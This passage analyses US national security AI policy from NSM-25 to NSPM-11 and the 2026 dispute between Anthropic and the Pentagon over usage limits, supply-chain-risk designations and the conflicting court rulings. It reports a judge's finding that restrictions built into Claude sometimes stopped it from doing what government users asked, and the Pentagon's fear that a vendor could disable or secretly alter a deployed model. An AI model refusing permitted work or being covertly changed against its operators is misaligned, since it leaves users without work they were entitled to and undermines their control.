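### Did NSM-25 slow adoption?

The White House fact sheet on NSPM-11 says NSM-25 "burdened American AI adoption with ideological mandates" and fostered dangerous dependence on single vendors. If so, NSM-25 would have hindered the labs' defense business.

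The claim about vendors conflicts with what Biden ordered. He told agencies to promote competition when choosing contractors. His procurement group had to simplify the rules to give the government "a wide range of AI systems" and keep the market competitive. It also had to encourage interoperability, which makes it easier to replace one supplier's product with another's.

One part of NSM-25 gives the White House some support. Biden also wanted agencies to consolidate their purchasing of general-purpose AI and share access to it for economies of scale, which can leave many agencies relying on one supplier. But there is no sign that any dependence arose this way. Freedberg reports that Claude was the first commercial language model authorized for classified networks, and agencies can use only approved models on those networks. Approving Claude's competitors faster would have given agencies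 more choice, and Biden had asked for that too. The recommendations on purchasing were due four months after Trump took office, so his administration shares the blame if nobody followed them up.

The complaint about burdens is stronger, because the Framework's risk assessments, annual inventories of high-impact uses and waiver reports all take staff time, as do NSM-25's deadlines and progress reports. The "ideological mandates" were presumably the provisions on bias and civil rights, and perhaps the one that tied data center construction to climate goals.

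However, the fact sheet doesn't name any system that these requirements delayed. The Pentagon opened GenAI.mil and arranged its classified-network agreements while NSM-25 was in force. Either the requirements weren't very burdensome or officials paid them little attention. They may have slowed adoption, but they evidently didn't prevent it.

Contractors did not see NSM-25 as an obstacle when it came out. Six days after the signing, Fuentes, McAdams and Slaughter (2024), in *White House Memo on U.S. Leadership in AI Signals Opportunities*, presented it to government contracting clients of the law firm Holland & Knight as a source of business. Law firms like to tell clients about opportunities, so this is only mild evidence against the White House's account.

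### Support from people who wanted safeguards

NSPM-11 had some unexpected supporters. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for AI safeguards, praised it in *White House National Security AI Memorandum Takes Meaningful Steps* (Rocco) for updating military AI policy and bringing in technical talent. Nguyen thought Trump had treated both speed and safeguards as necessary. Nguyen also argued that because the government can't build frontier models itself, it has to gain some control over the companies that do, by buying from several of them and insisting on reliable products.

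Klare considers the June directives more cautious than Trump's 2025 policy, which focused on removing regulation. EPIC considers NSPM-11 less cautious than Biden's policy. Both can be right, since they are making comparisons with different earlier policies. But much of the caution Klare describes concerns unreliable models and uncooperative suppliers, while EPIC was worried about what the government itself might do.

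Nguyen wanted Congress to write the main provisions into law, including the ban on unlawful domestic surveillance, because he didn't think the executive should set that limit alone. Senator Elizabeth Warren demanded hearings on whether rapid adoption would leave Americans exposed, according to The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster*. Congressional oversight may have become harder since. Crowell & Moring reported that on 20 November 2026 Trump ordered federal contractors to tell the White House immediately about congressional requests concerning their work with the executive branch, and to withhold whatever officials judged privileged.

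### What has come out since June 2026

NSPM-11 set eleven deadlines, four on 3 September and seven on 3 October 2026. Some of the results will be classified, and few of the others have been made public.

The first visible step came on 12 June, when Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12* (2026). It re-established the Committee on National Security Systems, one of the two bodies responsible for the AI governance policy. The committee's members are computer security specialists: the chief information officers of the Pentagon, the intelligence community and the federal government, together with the NSA. The Attorney General can only recommend an adviser. Trump also ordered a report on cloud services for classified work and tied it to the computing roadmap in NSPM-11. It is unclear whether the committee and the budget office finished the governance policy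 on time.

The update to the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, last revised in January 2023, attracted the most attention. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* described the directive as the center of an argument over whether the government had adequate rules for AI in military strikes. Crowell & Moring thought a new version might radically change the American approach to AI in warfare. Horowitz considered an update sensible and said people had expected one anyway. *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) argued in July for a limited revision to address disagreement over what "autonomous weapons" means.

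No public report shows that the Pentagon had issued the new directive by early December, three months after the deadline. The current version is public, so people would probably have noticed a replacement.

The department has continued to issue other AI policies. Its chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, approved procedures, effective 8 September, for developing software with AI (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*). The department is also setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command, which Hegseth proposed in the fall. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) described the latest instructions on 2 December. The department began organizing the command before publishing the updated rules it would have to follow. Neither the procedures nor the command has a known link to NSPM-11, and the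 Pentagon may have acted on its own initiative in both cases.

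## What does the 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon show?

When Hegseth ordered in January 2026 that Pentagon contracts allow "any lawful use" of a supplier's AI, Anthropic refused. It was willing to drop most of its restrictions on military customers but not its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon labeled the company a supply chain risk and began removing Claude from its systems. Two federal courts have since reached opposite conclusions about whether the Pentagon acted lawfully.

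OpenAI's October 2024 statement suggested that NSM-25 drew companies into defense work by limiting what agencies could do with AI. The dispute helps test that idea. If such limits made defense work acceptable to the labs, weaker limits should have driven some of them away.

### How the talks broke down

Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California described the events, most of them undisputed, in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In the fall of 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil. Officials said Anthropic must first remove all its usage restrictions and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses".

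Anthropic had already loosened its restrictions on government use considerably. Its June 2024 exceptions for intelligence agencies kept a ban on malicious cyber operations, but by January 2026 its terms for Pentagon users allowed offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. In the talks, it agreed to drop most of the remaining restrictions.

From December, Dario Amodei exchanged emails and draft contract language with Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering. Amodei argued that Claude couldn't yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably. Anthropic also believed that AI allowed kinds of surveillance that existing law "was not written to address", and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

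Amodei met Hegseth on 24 February. According to Anthropic's head of policy, whose account the government didn't dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable. But he said that no vendor would hold a veto over the department, and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept its terms. If Anthropic refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. He was therefore threatening to treat Anthropic either as a danger to national security or as essential to it.

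Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, Trump posted an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Agencies such as the Pentagon had six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. He signed the formal designation on 3 March, and the department's chief information officer gave its offices 180 days to remove Claude. On 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei about their latest draft contract: "I think we are very close here."

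### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth made two designations under different laws, as Anthropic (2026) explained in an appeal brief. Anthropic challenged both on 9 March in separate courts.

| | First designation | Second designation |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252 of Title 10 | Section 4713 of Title 41 |
| Whose sabotage the law covers | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Court | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
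| Ruling | Unlawful, 27 August 2026 | Lawful by two votes to one, 25 September 2026 |
| Why the Pentagon acted, in the judges' view | Anthropic's public criticism | Anthropic's refusal of an essential contract term |

Judge Lin had already suspended the first designation, along with Trump's order and Hegseth's boycott, on 26 March. In August she found that officials had punished Anthropic for its speech, in breach of the First Amendment, and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. The Pentagon's entire justification was a four-page memo that Michael, who was negotiating the contract, had written one business day after Hegseth announced the designation. Pentagon rules called for the risk assessment to come from the under secretary for intelligence. However, Lin rejected Anthropic's claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers.

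The appeals court was more deferential from the start. In April, its judges declined to suspend the second designation while they reviewed it. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, they weighed a "relatively contained" financial harm to one company against judicial management of the military's AI supply during a conflict. In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that the Pentagon had "ample support" for considering Claude a security risk. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

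The different wording of the two laws may explain part of the disagreement, since "any person" describes Anthropic more easily than "an adversary" does. But the judges also disagreed about why the Pentagon had acted. If Lin is right, another lab that refused the Pentagon's terms quietly might only have lost the contract, whereas if Katsas is right, any lab that insists on limits the department won't accept could face exclusion.

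### Where Anthropic stands in late 2026

Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argued that the ruling gave Hegseth "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. On 20 November, while the request was pending, Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) predicted that the full court would take the case because it had reversed rulings in favor of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

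Meanwhile, the Pentagon may keep Claude out of its systems. Vincent (2026) reported in September, in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, that the department had nearly finished moving its classified work off Claude.

Defense contractors' position is less clear. Government lawyers had conceded that the first designation didn't stop contractors from using Claude for other customers, or even as a general tool for writing software for a Pentagon system, as the law firm Wiley reported in *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*. But Lin struck down that designation, and the one still in force is under the other law. In Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, lawyers at the firm Blank Rome advised contractors to assess whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely. A cautious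 contractor might drop Claude even where the law allows its use.

The rest of the government has not cut Anthropic off. In April the company announced that it would make its new model, Mythos, available for defensive cybersecurity work, and Amodei discussed the model with senior White House officials. Judge Lin cites news reports that the National Security Agency and NASA had begun deploying Mythos. The NSA is part of the Defense Department, so it was reportedly adopting Anthropic's newest model while other parts of the department were removing older ones.

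### Who controls a model the military depends on

Anthropic argued that a supplier may decide what it sells, and that a customer who dislikes the terms may go elsewhere. Amodei accepted that the military makes military decisions, and said the company had never objected to a particular operation. He presented the two limits as a judgment about what Claude could safely do, which Anthropic, as its developer, was well placed to make.

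The limits also existed only in the contract. According to evidence that the government didn't rebut, Anthropic can't access, alter or shut down a copy of Claude once the Pentagon has deployed it, and can't see what military staff ask it to do. This lack of access was a good answer to officials who feared interference, but it also meant Anthropic largely had to trust the department to keep to the terms.

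The Pentagon argued that commanders need tools that will work in a war, whatever the supplier thinks of it. Michael told the court that Anthropic's leaders had said at a December meeting that the department would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the limits. If so, an executive could have held up an urgent operation. The department also complained that someone at Anthropic had questioned a contractor about the use of Claude in an operation. Amodei had confirmed before the designation that the company did not object to that use.

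Michael first warned that Anthropic might switch Claude off during an operation. The government later abandoned that claim and argued instead that Anthropic might secretly alter a future version. This was a better argument, because the military needs new models to keep up and Anthropic trains its own principles into Claude. Katsas wrote that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. Lin examined one such case at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, where staff had been using the ordinary commercial model. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem.

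At a hearing in May, Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Other labs' models are black boxes too, and the government conceded in the California case that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any of them. Its remaining argument was that it couldn't trust the company. Lin noted that the Pentagon and its cloud providers test every new Claude model before approving it.

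Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who filed a brief supporting the Pentagon, made a more moderate case for it. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) accepted that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but thought Lin had given too little weight to the uncertainty created when a supplier the military depends on reserves control over lawful uses.

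Thayer's point is a good reason for the Pentagon to choose another supplier, which Lin agreed it could do, but a weaker reason for a designation meant to stop sabotage. The government argued that its ordinary purchasing powers wouldn't address Anthropic's role as a subcontractor to companies such as Palantir. Lin replied that Michael hadn't mentioned this concern in his memo and that other rules appeared to cover it.

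NSPM-11 has since directed agencies to ensure that no supplier can disable a system they depend on. In Nguyen and Horowitz's assessment of that memorandum, Nguyen argues that the standoff left open who decides what the military may lawfully do with AI: the lab, the executive branch, the courts or Congress.

### OpenAI's agreement

OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon on 27 February, within hours of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic. It described the terms again on 8 July in *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026). The contract ruled out using OpenAI's technology for mass domestic surveillance, for directing autonomous weapons systems, or for high-stakes automated decisions. The first two restrictions look much like those over which the Pentagon had just expelled Anthropic.

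The wording may explain the difference. OpenAI's July statement summarizes the restrictions without quoting them or specifying who decides whether a use breaks them. A ban on surveillance would conflict with "all lawful uses" only if it covered some legal surveillance.

Amodei gave a harsher explanation in an internal memo that The Information published. He dismissed the safeguards in OpenAI's deal as "safety theater" and thought the Pentagon disfavored Anthropic because it hadn't supported Trump, had supported AI regulation and had kept to its limits. He was writing about a rival on the day it announced its deal, which is a reason to discount his view somewhat. Katsas found that Anthropic's support for regulation was not the reason for its exclusion. OpenAI now also supports legislation on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon is not known to have punished it for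 that.

The two companies also described their own authority differently. OpenAI wrote that many of the most important questions about government AI belong to the democratic process, and that companies should help inform those decisions, "not make them alone". Anthropic told the court that giving up its limits would contradict its deeply held values. Hegseth objected above all to a supplier having a veto, so he may have found OpenAI easier to deal with even if the restrictions were similar.

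The July statement accompanied a set of National Security Principles covering OpenAI's current and future work for the military, intelligence agencies and police. OpenAI held listening sessions with staff and brought in David Kris, a national security expert, to help with the process and give his independent judgment. Employees had complained about the Anduril deal, so the principles were probably meant for staff as well as customers. OpenAI published the principles while expanding its work on cyber and biological defense for the United States and its allies.

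### Google, xAI and the rest of the industry

Google and xAI kept working with the Pentagon. Hegseth told Anthropic in February that the department's many other vendors had never raised such concerns. He was trying to win a negotiation, and OpenAI's contract suggests that he exaggerated. Still, neither Google nor xAI is known to have had a comparable public dispute with him. Google and SpaceX, which owns xAI, joined the May agreements for classified networks. In June the Pentagon was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements for Claude, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026).

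Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the appeals court. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket, four technology trade groups also filed in support of Anthropic, including ITI, to which Google belongs. So a group representing Google opposed the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic while Google stood to gain from it. A company can reasonably want a competitor's business without wanting the government to be able to punish suppliers in this way.

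### Did the labs need the government's limits?

Most of the evidence suggests that the AI labs didn't need the Framework's rules to stay in defense work. The rules were supposed to reassure them, but no lab is known to have given up defense work because Trump rescinded the Framework in June. OpenAI was expanding its government work a month later.

Anthropic is the obvious exception, but the loss of government limits doesn't explain its departure. It insisted on its two restrictions and lost its place at the Pentagon while the Framework was still in force. The Framework also wouldn't have met Anthropic's concerns, since it didn't cover autonomous weapons and its ban on tracking people was narrow. Anthropic worried that surveillance law was out of date, so an official promise to obey the law wouldn't have helped much.

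This test warrants caution. The labs signed the May agreements before Trump rescinded the Framework, and the six months since then are a short time for a company to wind down defense work. Some labs may also be waiting for the governance policy that Trump ordered.

The labs may instead have disliked the change but stayed because leaving would cost too much. The Pentagon's direct payments mattered little to them, but they could lose much more revenue from other customers. Anthropic told the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California that the full penalties would cut its revenue from defense contractors and other Pentagon-related clients by 50 to 100 percent. It expected to lose several billion dollars of revenue in 2026. More than a hundred business customers had contacted it with doubts about associating with it. Anthropic had an interest in giving a high estimate, but even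 a $1 billion loss would be 500 times the $2 million that CDAO had first committed to it.

After seeing this, other labs would have had good reason to avoid a similar dispute. Fear may explain why none has publicly refused the Pentagon's terms since February, although labs with no objection would have behaved the same way. But fear can't explain why they entered defense work, because OpenAI, Google and xAI had all accepted Pentagon agreements in the summer of 2025, months before Hegseth threatened anyone.

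Companies may also have still wanted limits but moved them into their contracts. OpenAI's agreement supports this, since its ban on high-stakes automated decisions partly overlaps with the Framework's rules on high-impact uses. OpenAI may have relied on the government's limits in 2024 and decided by 2026 that it needed its own. It negotiated them before Trump rescinded the Framework, so it wasn't replacing limits it had already lost. More likely, it wanted terms that a president couldn't change just by signing a new memorandum, and that it could show its employees.

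Limits of some kind probably did make defense work easier for OpenAI and Anthropic to accept, but the labs had ways to get them other than the Framework. The Framework could have reassured a hesitant company in 2024 without being necessary to its decision.

### Drawing companies in and keeping them in

Hegseth's threats differed from the kind of pull NSM-25 might have had on AI companies, because exclusion only threatens a company that already sells to the government or its contractors, or hopes to. In October 2024 Anthropic had little federal business to lose, as far as is known. By 2026 the military was using Claude and contractors had built it into their products, so Hegseth could do the company real damage.

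Biden's memorandum could have attracted AI companies to defense work but not forced them into it, because it set no penalty for labs that stayed away or insisted on their own terms. Hegseth's threats against Anthropic relied on older laws, not on the memorandum.

The dispute also produced new evidence about when Anthropic started seeking classified work. According to Judge Lin, the Pentagon's security agency gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance after vetting it for 18 months. Anthropic had the clearance before Trump's order of 27 February 2026, so the vetting must have begun by about the end of August 2024, roughly two months before Biden signed NSM-25. According to the D.C. Circuit's April order, reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026), the Pentagon began using Claude in connection with military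 operations in 2024. The signed memorandum can't have prompted Anthropic to seek the clearance, though the company may have known that a memorandum was coming.

The threat didn't get Anthropic to keep working with the Pentagon on the Pentagon's terms. The company kept its limits, and the department had to replace Claude on its classified networks. Horowitz asked how the United States would benefit from losing a leading AI company's talent and technology.

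The designation could also discourage companies that haven't yet entered defense work. Trade groups told Lin that their members feared similar treatment without any findings or process. Anthropic warned in its rehearing petition that American companies risk punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Some companies evidently accepted the risk. In May, two months after Hegseth signed the designation, the startup Reflection AI joined the agreements for classified networks.
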